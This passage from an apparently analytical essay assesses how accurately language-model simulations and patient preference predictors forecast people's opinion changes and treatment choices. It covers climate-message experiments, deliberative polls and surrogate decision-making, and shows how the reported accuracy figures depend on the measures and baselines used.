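| Effects: policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Effects: trees planted | 7.1 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 8.6 |

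The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regression did, even though only the regression had been fitted to other participants' answers. The models' errors in predicting the interventions' effects averaged about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regression. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each intervention, using thousands of people's responses to it. Such a regression could not have forecast the effect of an untried message. Some of every method's error also comes from imprecision in the observed effects, since each intervention reached only about 80 people per country on average.

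A model can predict answers well and effects badly because an effect is a small difference between two averages. Suppose one model's predictions are 10 points too high for everybody. Its errors cancel out in the subtraction, so it gets the effect exactly right. Another model is perfect for the control group but 10 points too high for everyone who read the message. If the groups are equal in size, its average error on individual answers is only 5 points, but its estimate of the effect is off by 10. Someone who chose between these models by their fit to ordinary answers would pick the second, which is worse at predicting the effect.

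Across countries, GPT-4o-mini's error on individual answers was also weakly related, at most, to its error on effects. The correlation between the two was 0.22 for belief, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for trees planted. Only two countries were among both the ten where the model fitted people's answers best and the ten where it predicted effects best. Two random lists of ten from the 62 countries would typically share one or two.

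The choice of prompt also affected the two kinds of accuracy differently. In one method, the model inferred the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting the answer. This reduced the average error on effects by 34 to 41 percent, and almost all of the reduction was on beliefs and policies. When Li and Ji repeated the work on an experiment in 12 countries about climate disinformation, the same method had the largest average error on individual answers (29.7 points) and by far the smallest on effects (4.3 points). A prompt that gave the model the answers of six similar people as examples had the smallest error on individual answers (21.1 points), but its error on effects was 19.3 points.

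### Believing and acting

The models overestimated how consistently people act on their beliefs, an error that bears directly on informed choices. People who believed more firmly in climate change were only slightly more likely to have trees planted, with a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions the correlation was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 when the model reasoned from the person's values first. Li and Ji suggest that the training text may be responsible, because written accounts of behaviour usually give reasons for it and seldom dwell on the times when people failed to act on their beliefs.

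A twin with this tendency would expect the shopper to switch to the store brand as soon as she stopped believing that Bayer is stronger, even if she buys Bayer for some other reason. Li and Ji told the model that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes do. This slightly improved its predictions for one intervention, made almost no difference for another, and made it underestimate the effect of the third.

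The models also tended to exaggerate how much people's beliefs would change. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effect on belief by about 10 points for exercises that asked people to imagine something or feel strongly about it, such as the letter to a child. It overestimated the effect by about 8 points for facts and arguments, and by about 3 for appeals to patriotism and social norms. Li and Ji point out that an argument's effect comes mostly from its text, whereas the effect of an imaginative exercise depends on an experience that differs between people and is little recorded in writing.

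GPT-4o-mini's predictions varied with the content of the message. The researchers reworded the statement about scientific consensus to say that the causes of climate change were still being studied. With this weaker wording in the prompt, the model's predictions came about 4.5 points closer to people's actual response to the original message. The model had therefore predicted a shift in the right direction but made it far too large, even though each profile included the person's own estimate of the consensus. Predicting the effect of correcting a mistaken belief probably requires information about that belief, but this small model could not use the information well.

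### Why other forecasts look better

American survey experiments provide much more favourable evidence. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gathered 70 of these experiments, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each version of the materials, and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. These predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85 and matched or exceeded human forecasters' accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues also report high accuracy for unpublished studies, which the model could not have memorised. The project was later published in *Nature* as *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), with a slightly different archive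 of 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

These results and Li and Ji's can both be right, mainly because the two studies measure different things. A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, but the predictions are wrong by 6 points on average. Predicting no effect from any message would be wrong by only 2. Li and Ji list the 2024 working paper among studies that found that simulations exaggerated effects. Park and colleagues' twins likewise had a correlation of 0.92 but showed effects almost five times too large.

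The experiments differed as well. The American archive covers many unrelated studies, so a model can probably achieve much of its correlation by recognising which kinds of intervention tend to have large effects. Li and Ji's 11 interventions all concern one subject, and the model had to predict their effects separately in each of 62 countries. The American experiments averaged about 1,700 participants, so their results are less noisy than Li and Ji's, which are based on about 80 people per group. GPT-4 was also larger than any of the three models Li and Ji used. The American studies measured survey responses, whereas some of the worst errors in the climate study were on the tree-planting task.

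For some purposes a good ranking is enough. If a pharmacy wants to know which of ten leaflets would persuade the most customers to try the store brand, a model that ranks them correctly will save it money even if it overstates every leaflet's effect. But predicting informed choices requires estimating how many shoppers would switch, and an assistant has to predict whether its own user would, which average effects cannot show.

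### The same people before and after

Researchers have to ask the same person twice to score predictions of individual change. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this with 391 people in the UK in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and rated the statement again. Each participant did this for statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

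The researchers then simulated each participant with six language models. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, scores on a ten-question personality test, familiarity with the subject, first rating and the comments they had read. The model then predicted their second rating. In the table, overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average difference but not in the average error.

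| Model | Average error (points) | Average difference, person minus model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 mini was almost exactly right on average but had the second-largest error for individuals. A researcher who looked only at the average would have judged it the best of the six models. Llama was the only model whose average difference was statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests.

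The models already knew each person's first rating, and most people's views don't move far after three comments, so an error of 0.64 on a five-point scale should be compared with the error from predicting no change. The average error of that no-change baseline equals the average size of people's changes. If that average is below 0.64, the baseline would have beaten all six models, and if it is above 0.90, all six would have beaten the baseline. Pohl and colleagues plot the average change in a chart but don't compare it with the models' errors. They do report that support for a basic income fell by about 0.4 points on average, so the baseline's average error on that subject must have been at least about 0.4. They have released the data, so anyone could make the comparison.

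The pattern of the models' errors suggests that the baseline of predicting no change would be strong. People often kept their first rating, but those who changed it sometimes changed it a lot. The models predicted changes for more people, usually of a single point. On this scale, if more than half of a group would keep their ratings, predicting no change for everyone in it gives the smallest average error. A model that predicts a one-point change for everyone is wrong about the majority who kept their ratings and predicts too small a change for the few who changed their minds completely.

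Accurate predictions required the person's real starting view. When the researchers withheld it and had the models predict both ratings from the rest of the profile, all six produced first ratings that were too close to neutral, and their second ratings then differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographic details and personality scores had no consistent effect on the three models the researchers tested, which is understandable because those details barely predicted how the participants themselves changed. Most of the useful information in the prompt was the person's actual rating before reading, which is also the only information the no-change baseline uses.

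Predicting who will change also requires predicting which arguments each person finds persuasive. Participants ranked the three comments by how convincing they found them, and the models predicted each participant's ranking. The correlations between the predicted and actual rankings were all close to zero (−0.04 to 0.02). Participants disagreed about which comments were good, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating. In the shopper's case, a model might identify "the active ingredient is identical" as a good argument without being able to predict whether it would persuade her.

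The wording of a statement affected some models' responses much more than people's. Half the participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and half saw the opposite statement. People's support fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Among the participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 points in the group that saw the statement in favour, but hardly changed in the group that saw the one against. Averaging the two groups would partly hide this difference.

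Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found similar problems when people saw one another's opinions. They simulated 341 participants who had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. The participants had then seen how other people rated the statements and why, and could revise their own ratings. Each of the 12 models received a participant's demographic facts and personality scores, and started from its own prediction of that person's first rating. The correlation between these predictions and the real ratings was at most 0.31. The models then changed their ratings more than people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more consistently towards the others' opinions. A model's changes were only weakly related to those of the person it was simulating. Proma and colleagues deliberately used short profiles to test whether digital twins would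 work without the detailed data that few researchers have.

### What a deliberating public would decide

A deliberative poll is an attempt to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers first survey a random, representative sample of citizens. They then give participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups to discuss the issue, and let them question experts with opposing views. Finally, they survey the same people again. The second survey is probably the closest thing in politics to a measurement of informed choices, at least for a group and for the information the organisers provided.

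Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, so it would be useful to predict their results. In 2018, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried a simpler version of this task, using machine learning to predict people's slow judgements from their quick ones. A deliberative poll adds briefings, experts and other people's arguments to the extra thought that goes into a slow judgement.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested current models against a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day discussion session. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 percent wanted to resume construction at first, 59.3 percent after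 the study materials and 59.2 percent at the end.

The organisers had drawn the panel from respondents to the first survey, whose individual records they published. Jang and colleagues used 498 of these records to build simulated citizens, whom they matched to the panel on first opinion, sex and age. Each simulation received the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side.

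| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

Simulated support for resuming construction started anywhere from 29 to 89 percent, and all six models ended with a majority for halting it, whereas the panel recommended resuming. The information summaries reduced support in five of the six models, while the panel's support rose slightly after its own study materials. At that stage two models came close to the panel's figure, but only because they had started too high and moved in the wrong direction. Predicting no change from the panel's first survey would have given a result 2.2 points from the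 final figure, while the closest model was 10 points away.

However, that comparison makes the baseline look better than it is, because the percentages leave out people who were undecided. At the first survey, 35.8 percent of the panel were undecided, and by the end only 3.3 percent were. Support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37 to 57 percent of the whole panel (calculated from the study's figures). The deliberation changed many people's answers, although the balance between the two sides hardly moved.

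When Jang and colleagues allowed "undecided" as an answer, between 13 and 29 percent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the panel's final split. All six models did better by this measure than the no-change baseline, for which the figure is about 33 percent. They correctly predicted that most of the undecided would choose a side, but this was easy to expect after three days of discussion. Dividing the undecided in the same proportions as those who had already chosen would have left less than 4 percent of answers to change.

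All six models gave the correct result when the researchers asked about the poll directly, so their errors cannot have come from not knowing the outcome. The plant's name didn't explain the errors either. When the researchers replaced it with a fictional one, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

### Changing sides without hearing the arguments

The simulated citizens often changed their minds during the debates, and their discussions looked convincing. In other debates, on Korean environmental and family policies, they gave reasons, answered one another's points and were respectful. To test whether the arguments caused the changes, Jang and colleagues ran the same simulations as monologues, in which each citizen spoke three times without seeing what the others said. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of the citizens changed sides in the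 policy debates and 39 to 44 percent did in the monologues. On the nuclear question, the monologues also ended with a majority for halting construction in every model, and the share in favor was within 9 percentage points of the debate result.

If a twin's answer changes about as often when it is given no new information, then a change after the shopper's twin is told about the ingredient is weak evidence that this information caused the change. Predicting the effect of a fact therefore requires comparing the twin's answer with a second run that leaves the fact out, just as a clinical trial needs a control group.

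The stated source of an argument also had a very large effect on whether simulated citizens changed sides. The researchers gave each one an argument against its current position and varied only the label. GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens changed sides 18 percent of the time when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert, 75 percent when it had no label, and 93 percent when it was attributed to the citizen's own previous turn. Some difference is reasonable because people trust some sources more than others, but a person doesn't abandon her position because she is told she has just argued for the opposite one. The model's answers probably changed to stay consistent with the conversation in its prompt.

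Jang and colleagues also reminded each simulated citizen of the real respondent's first answer. The final percentages for resuming construction then rose to between 43 and 54, closer to the panel's 59, mostly because the simulations adopted whatever side the reminder gave them. Among those whose own view after reading the summaries differed from the reminder, 88 to 100 percent ended on the side it named. The simulation with the reminder was therefore largely equivalent to predicting that people would keep their first answer. Pohl and colleagues' models also needed the starting view, but they then moved away from it.

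### Individual changes behind a steady average

Nobody can check how well these simulations predicted individual members of the Shin-Kori panel, because the organisers never released individual answers from the later surveys. Those who had taken sides may have changed their minds even though the average stayed steady. If one person moves from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale and another moves from 7 to 3, the average stays the same.

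Deliberation seems to produce a lot of this kind of movement. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls about the metaverse and generative AI, with 6,342 and 1,529 people in the respective analyses. Both included a control group that only answered the two surveys. For each question, the researchers measured how much people's order, from most to least favourable, changed between the surveys. It changed more among those who deliberated than in the control group on 97 percent of the questions in the first poll and 93 percent in the second.

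Individual changes can also be smaller than the errors that twins usually make. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. Those who discussed the proposals changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. The no-change baseline would therefore have been wrong by an average of 9 to 13 percent of the range. Peng and colleagues' twins were wrong by about 25 percent of the range on new questions. The questions and people were different, but a twin would have to be much more accurate to match a person's own earlier answer.

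The study was designed for a different purpose, to judge whether AI models influence people in a desirable way. On 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, people's average shifts in opinion after talking to a model correlated positively with the shifts that deliberation had produced. The control group showed no sign of this correlation. However, disagreement between the parties shrank in the deliberative polls but not after the conversations. Still, the experiment suggests an alternative to simulating an informed public, which is to inform real people cheaply through a ten-minute conversation and then ask them for their views.

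### What the models knew and what people read

Defenders of digital twins can fairly object that none of these studies tested a good one. Li and Ji's profiles contained a handful of background facts, Jang and colleagues' contained five, and the other two simulation studies added a short personality test. None of them built twins from a long interview or hundreds of answers, used an information treatment, and scored the predicted change for each person. Peng and colleagues' study of hotel fees and similar charges used detailed twins, but it has no ratings from before people read the definitions.

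More relevant data would probably help, as the starting view did in Pohl and colleagues' study, and better models might too. Li and Ji used three small, older models, and Proma and colleagues used only models they could run on their own computers. Pohl and colleagues found that the largest conventional model in each of two further families had that family's smallest error, although a small model could do better than a much bigger one from another family. Weak models are a less likely explanation for the Shin-Kori result, because that test included recent ones, and GPT-6-sol ended further from the panel than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. But Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and gave them only short debates, a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators.

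Another limitation is that these experiments gave people more than information. The climate interventions included patriotic appeals and frightening news as well as facts. The Reddit comments were opinions, and Pohl and colleagues told participants afterwards that some might have contained false claims. A person who believed a false comment and changed her rating was worse informed than before, yet a model that predicted the change would still be scored as correct. Every participant in that study also read comments, so there was no control group to show how many would have changed their ratings without them.

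Even in a well-run deliberative poll, it is hard to separate the influence of facts from that of other people. Goyal and colleagues analysed transcripts from a third event, in which American students discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. Opinions tended to shift towards a proposal when more of the group spoke in favour of it, and the link was stronger when the speakers justified their views with examples or anecdotes. Raising new points made no comparable difference. Participants may have been responding sensibly to good reasons, or partly just agreeing with those around them. The event had no control group, so the transcripts can't show which explanation is right. Decision aids for patients, which set out the options and their likely consequences, come closer to providing information alone.

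## Patients' treatment choices

An unconscious patient can't use a decision aid, and someone else has to choose for her. In much of the world this person, called a surrogate and usually a close relative, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding six months after her heart stopped. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

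Patients often cannot make their own treatment decisions. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to make important decisions about their care when those decisions were needed. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70 percent of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and that only about 5 percent of patients can make that decision themselves.

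The usual rule for surrogates is substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, splits this rule into a factual question and an ethical claim. The factual question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the ethical claim is that others should act on the answer. A patient who was able to decide would normally have heard from her doctors about her prognosis and what each treatment involves. So the factual question is what she would choose if she knew the facts a doctor would explain.

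### How well relatives predict

To test how well surrogates predict patients' choices, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in hypothetical situations, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. They use hypothetical situations because an unconscious patient can't say whether her husband predicted her choice correctly. In one such situation, a stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake up. The question is whether you would want to be revived if your heart stopped.

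Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and more than 90 percent of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either.

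Surrogates' accuracy varies widely between studies. In a table of studies about dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median of 71 percent and a range from 33 to 100 percent. The evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment preferences beforehand helps. The review of 16 studies found no benefit, but in one of the dementia studies surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, earlier conversations seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

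Tossing a coin is too easy a comparison for the 68 percent figure, just as random guessing is too easy a comparison for digital twins. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports how 200 pairs answered questions about treatment for a stroke. Its results let us compare the surrogates with someone who always predicts the patients' most common answer (the middle column is calculated from the study's counts).

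| Decision | Always predicting the most common answer | Surrogates' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Take a clot-dissolving drug, or have no treatment | 97.5% | 96% |
| Have a procedure to remove the clot, or take the drug | 90.5% | 87% |
| Join a randomised trial, or take the drug | 78.5% | 74% |

In all three cases, a stranger who knew only what most patients want would have predicted the patients' choices more accurately than the people who knew them. The study also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of answers match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios. The surrogates could hardly tell which patients didn't want the drug in the first scenario, and were right so often only because nearly everybody wants it.

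### Predicting from other patients

Shalowitz and colleagues drew the practical conclusion that a statistical rule might do as well as a relative. From American opinion surveys they built a very simple one. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that she doesn't. The rule contains nothing about the individual patient. On the scenarios where they could make the comparison, it was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time. (Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

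The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. They proposed surveying many people about hypothetical treatments, finding out how the answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and using these patterns to estimate what a particular patient would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 respondents, 78.9 percent of whom said they would want such a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for somebody else. Of these, 21 supported the predictor, although a major theme was that surrogates should stay in charge of how decisions are made.

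Critics object that predicting S's choice from those of other women in their twenties takes no account of her own reasons, even if most of them would refuse tube feeding. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, in effect a digital twin for medical decisions. They would train a language model further on the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and, ideally, her answers to questions about treatment. Her family and doctors could then ask the model what she would want.

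### How accurate the personalised versions are

Evidence on accuracy is still limited. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a prototype that Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built with other machine-learning methods. Its predictions were up to 70.6 percent accurate, about as accurate as surrogates are usually estimated to be. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life, and cost. GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70 percent of the withheld choices, but the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers.

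The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project reports a higher figure, 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype. The announcement omits the number of participants, how often guessing the most common answer would have been right, and whether participants chose before seeing the system's suggestion. The order matters a good deal because getting people to agree with a suggestion is much easier than predicting what they would choose without it.

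Defenders also appeal to digital twins. Earp and colleagues cite the 85 percent from the first version of Park and colleagues' interview study, and write that something like 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 percent is a normalised accuracy, whereas the surrogates' 68 percent is raw. The same twins' raw accuracy was 69 percent, which isn't directly comparable with 68 percent either, because many of the survey questions had more than two options and so were harder to guess. These figures therefore don't show that interview twins are already more accurate than surrogates.

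Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the interview study supports the proposal at all. The study's twins had a transcript in the prompt, while the proposed predictor would be trained on years of messages, and she expects training to work less well. (She too treats the normalised figure as raw accuracy.) Some related evidence comes from moral choices about other people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked language models to predict which of two patients a particular person would give a kidney to. Showing the models 20 of that person's earlier decisions brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 percent of the time, so the decisions contained information about the person that the language models failed to use. This is stronger evidence against putting a few examples in a prompt than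 against further training.

### Answers to hypothetical questions

All of these scores use what somebody said about an imagined situation as the correct answer. Earp and colleagues point out that if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether they were right, and if she recovers, the experience may have changed what she wants. They conclude that hypothetical scenarios and studies of people who are close to losing capacity are the best tests available, and that it makes sense to compare methods on the same test.

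This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but it doesn't settle whether the people in these studies understood what they were choosing. The coma question is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain what resuscitation involves, how often it works in patients that ill, or what life is like for survivors. Someone who has seen resuscitation only on television might well answer yes, then think differently after talking to a doctor. Refolo and colleagues list lack of understanding, along with fear, distress and pressure from others, among the reasons patients make choices at odds with their own values.

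If a daughter predicts that her father would refuse a treatment and he has said he would accept it, the studies count her as wrong. She may be wrong, or she may have looked after a dying relative, know more than he does about what the treatment is like, and be right about what he would choose if he knew it too. The scores can't distinguish her from a daughter who substituted her own wishes for his.

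### What changes when patients see more

Randomised trials show that the amount of information people receive can strongly affect their treatment choices. In *Video Decision Support Tool for Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2009), Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues asked 200 people aged 65 or over which kind of care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Everyone heard a description of the condition, and about half, chosen at random, then watched a two-minute video of a woman who had it.

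| Preferred care | Description only (106 people) | Description and video (94 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care only | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care, such as antibiotics but not resuscitation | 19% | 9% |
| Everything that might prolong life | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |

The people in the first column had just listened to a description of the disease, so they were informed in the ordinary sense, but seeing it still made a large difference to people's choices.

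Suppose a researcher builds a predictor from people who have heard only the description, and it correctly predicts every person's choice. It will predict comfort care for 64 people in 100. If the same 100 people then watch the video and respond as the trial's participants did, 86 will choose comfort care. At least 22 people will have changed their answers, so the original predictions will be right for at most 78. They will be right for fewer if anyone switched away from comfort care, because more than 22 others must then have switched to it.

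Predicting "comfort care" for everyone would have been right for only 64 people before the video, but for 86 after it. The perfect predictor looks far better when judged on the choices people made before the video, but it would be a worse guide than this to the choices they made afterwards. The trial was fairly small, and the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 33 points (calculated from the trial's figures). Even at the lower end, some of the perfect predictor's correct predictions would be wrong after the video.

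The researchers asked people again after six weeks. In the group that had heard only the description, 29 percent gave a different answer, compared with 6 percent in the group that had seen the video. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35 in the description group and 0.79 in the video group, so the difference is not just a result of more people choosing comfort care after the video. Preferences that people form with little information may be rather unstable, and this instability raises a predictor's normalised accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Someone who knew nothing about any individual and always predicted comfort care for the description group would be right 64 percent of the time. Because the group repeated its own answers 71 percent of the time, that predictor's normalised accuracy would be 0.90.

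The video may have persuaded people instead of informing them. A film of selected scenes of one woman is bound to stir feelings, and a film of a contented patient might have moved preferences the other way. The stability of the answers over six weeks is some evidence that the effect wasn't a passing emotion, but a misleading impression can last that long too. It is also hard to say what it would mean to understand a condition that most people have never seen up close without having any feelings about it.

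El-Jawahri and colleagues (2010) found an even larger effect among 50 patients with malignant brain tumours, who were much closer to having to decide. Of the patients given only a description of the possible kinds of care, 22 percent preferred comfort care, compared with 91 percent of those who also saw a video of the treatments. With about 25 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap of nearly 70 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

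Most decision aids are leaflets, websites or videos for patients facing an ordinary choice, such as whether to have a joint replaced. The 2024 edition of the Cochrane review of these aids, by Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that was both informed and in line with what they said mattered to them. This second result matters for predictors because it suggests that under usual care many patients' choices are either poorly informed or out of line with their values. But the trials compare groups, so they don't show which patients would have chosen differently without the aid.

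### Whether a prediction can speak for the patient

Defenders of predictors hold that one way to respect a person who can no longer decide is to predict her choice correctly. Some critics reply that a machine can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer with the case of a relative who knows from a recent conversation that the patient would refuse a treatment, but doesn't know why. Few people would think that acting on this knowledge fails to respect her, so it seems unfair to demand more of a model. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, use the comparison with a relative against language models. A model's answer can depend on how someone phrases the question, and nobody would go on consulting a relative whose answer about life support changed with the wording.

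Other critics accept that predictions may be accurate but deny that accuracy is enough. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock to distinguish evidence of a patient's preferences from a decision she makes. A patient who writes an advance directive, a document setting out the treatment she wants if she loses capacity, provides evidence of her preferences but also makes a decision, much as someone who signs a will decides who inherits. Even an accurate prediction is only evidence. On this view, society should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what they would have written. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, goes further and argues that delivering the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting autonomy. He would justify predictors by other benefits, such as relieving relatives of some of the burden.

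Earp and colleagues largely agree that a directive should come first. They reply that most patients don't have one, that decades of campaigns have barely changed this, and that a review found no evidence that planning ahead makes people's care more likely to match their goals. S left no directive and has a family who disagree, so the alternative to a prediction is a guess by somebody under great stress. This seems right, but it supports using a predictor only if the predictor is at least as accurate as the family, so the argument depends on what the accuracy figures measure.

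The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would in fact make or at the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues, who defend such predictors, choose her values. They give the example of a patient with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused an intravenous drug when she could still decide. They think her doctors should not withhold the drug now for that reason. This concession matters more than they suggest, because a study that scored a predictor against her stated choices would count "refuse" as correct, even though the defenders themselves would call it a mistake. Agreement with stated choices is therefore at best indirect evidence that a predictor can identify what fits a patient's deeper values.

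A patient who misunderstands a treatment is in a similar position to the patient who fears needles. Her stated choice reflects both her values and a false belief, and a model trained to match it will tend to reproduce both. Critics object that people's stated preferences are unreliable, and Earp and colleagues respond that advance directives have the same problem. They do, but a directive at least carries the patient's authority, while a prediction of her uninformed choice lacks both that authority and her doctors' knowledge.

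Marchegiani's alternative would help with this. She proposes a search tool that finds a patient's relevant remarks and shows them word for word, with the date and context. She argues that if the patient's messages contain something relevant, her family can read it for themselves, and if they don't, a personalised predictor falls back on what people in general want while sounding like her. This perhaps overlooks cases where many small clues might together support a prediction that no single remark would. But a quoted remark has a clear advantage when the patient may have been poorly informed. Earp and colleagues imagine a patient, John, who in 1990 emailed Jack, whose father had lost the ability to communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. A doctor who reads the email can see what John was picturing, which a bare prediction of "refuse treatment"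 would not show, and can tell the family if John's outlook is much better than that of Jack's father.

Some commentators on the original proposal suggest using the predictor earlier, while the patient is well. It could draft an advance directive from its data about her, which she could then change or approve. Her review would give the document her authority, and it would also be a chance to inform her. A doctor could explain the treatments, or show her a video, before she goes through the draft. Each line she then changed would show a difference between the choice the model predicted and the choice she made once she knew more.

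## How to test predictions of informed choice

Researchers cannot observe a person's informed choice directly, so they need a proxy to score predictions of it. A patient who corrects a drafted directive after talking to her doctor comes close to showing her informed choice, but she might have changed some lines only because she read them on a different day. The four main proxies each have their own bias.

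### Four stand-ins

One approach is to inform people and ask them again, as deliberative polls and the before-and-after experiments do. The main bias is that people may respond to the researcher as well as to the facts. The aspirin shopper may switch from Bayer to please the researcher, or stay with it to avoid looking foolish.

Researchers can avoid this by studying people who already know the facts. Bronnenberg and colleagues used purchase data from American households that scanned the barcodes of what they bought, and linked it to a survey that asked the shoppers for the active ingredients of five headache remedies. The average respondent got 59 percent right, while pharmacists got 89 percent. Pharmacists chose national brands only 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average consumer.

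Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, so the researchers compared households with similar incomes and other demographics that bought in the same chain, market and quarter. A shopper who named every ingredient was 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than one who named none. Being a pharmacist or physician raised the likelihood by 15 points. But among shoppers who named every ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe, occupation made little difference, which suggests that what pharmacists know strongly influences what they choose. Knowing about headache remedies did not predict buying store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, so the knowledgeable shoppers were not simply thriftier.

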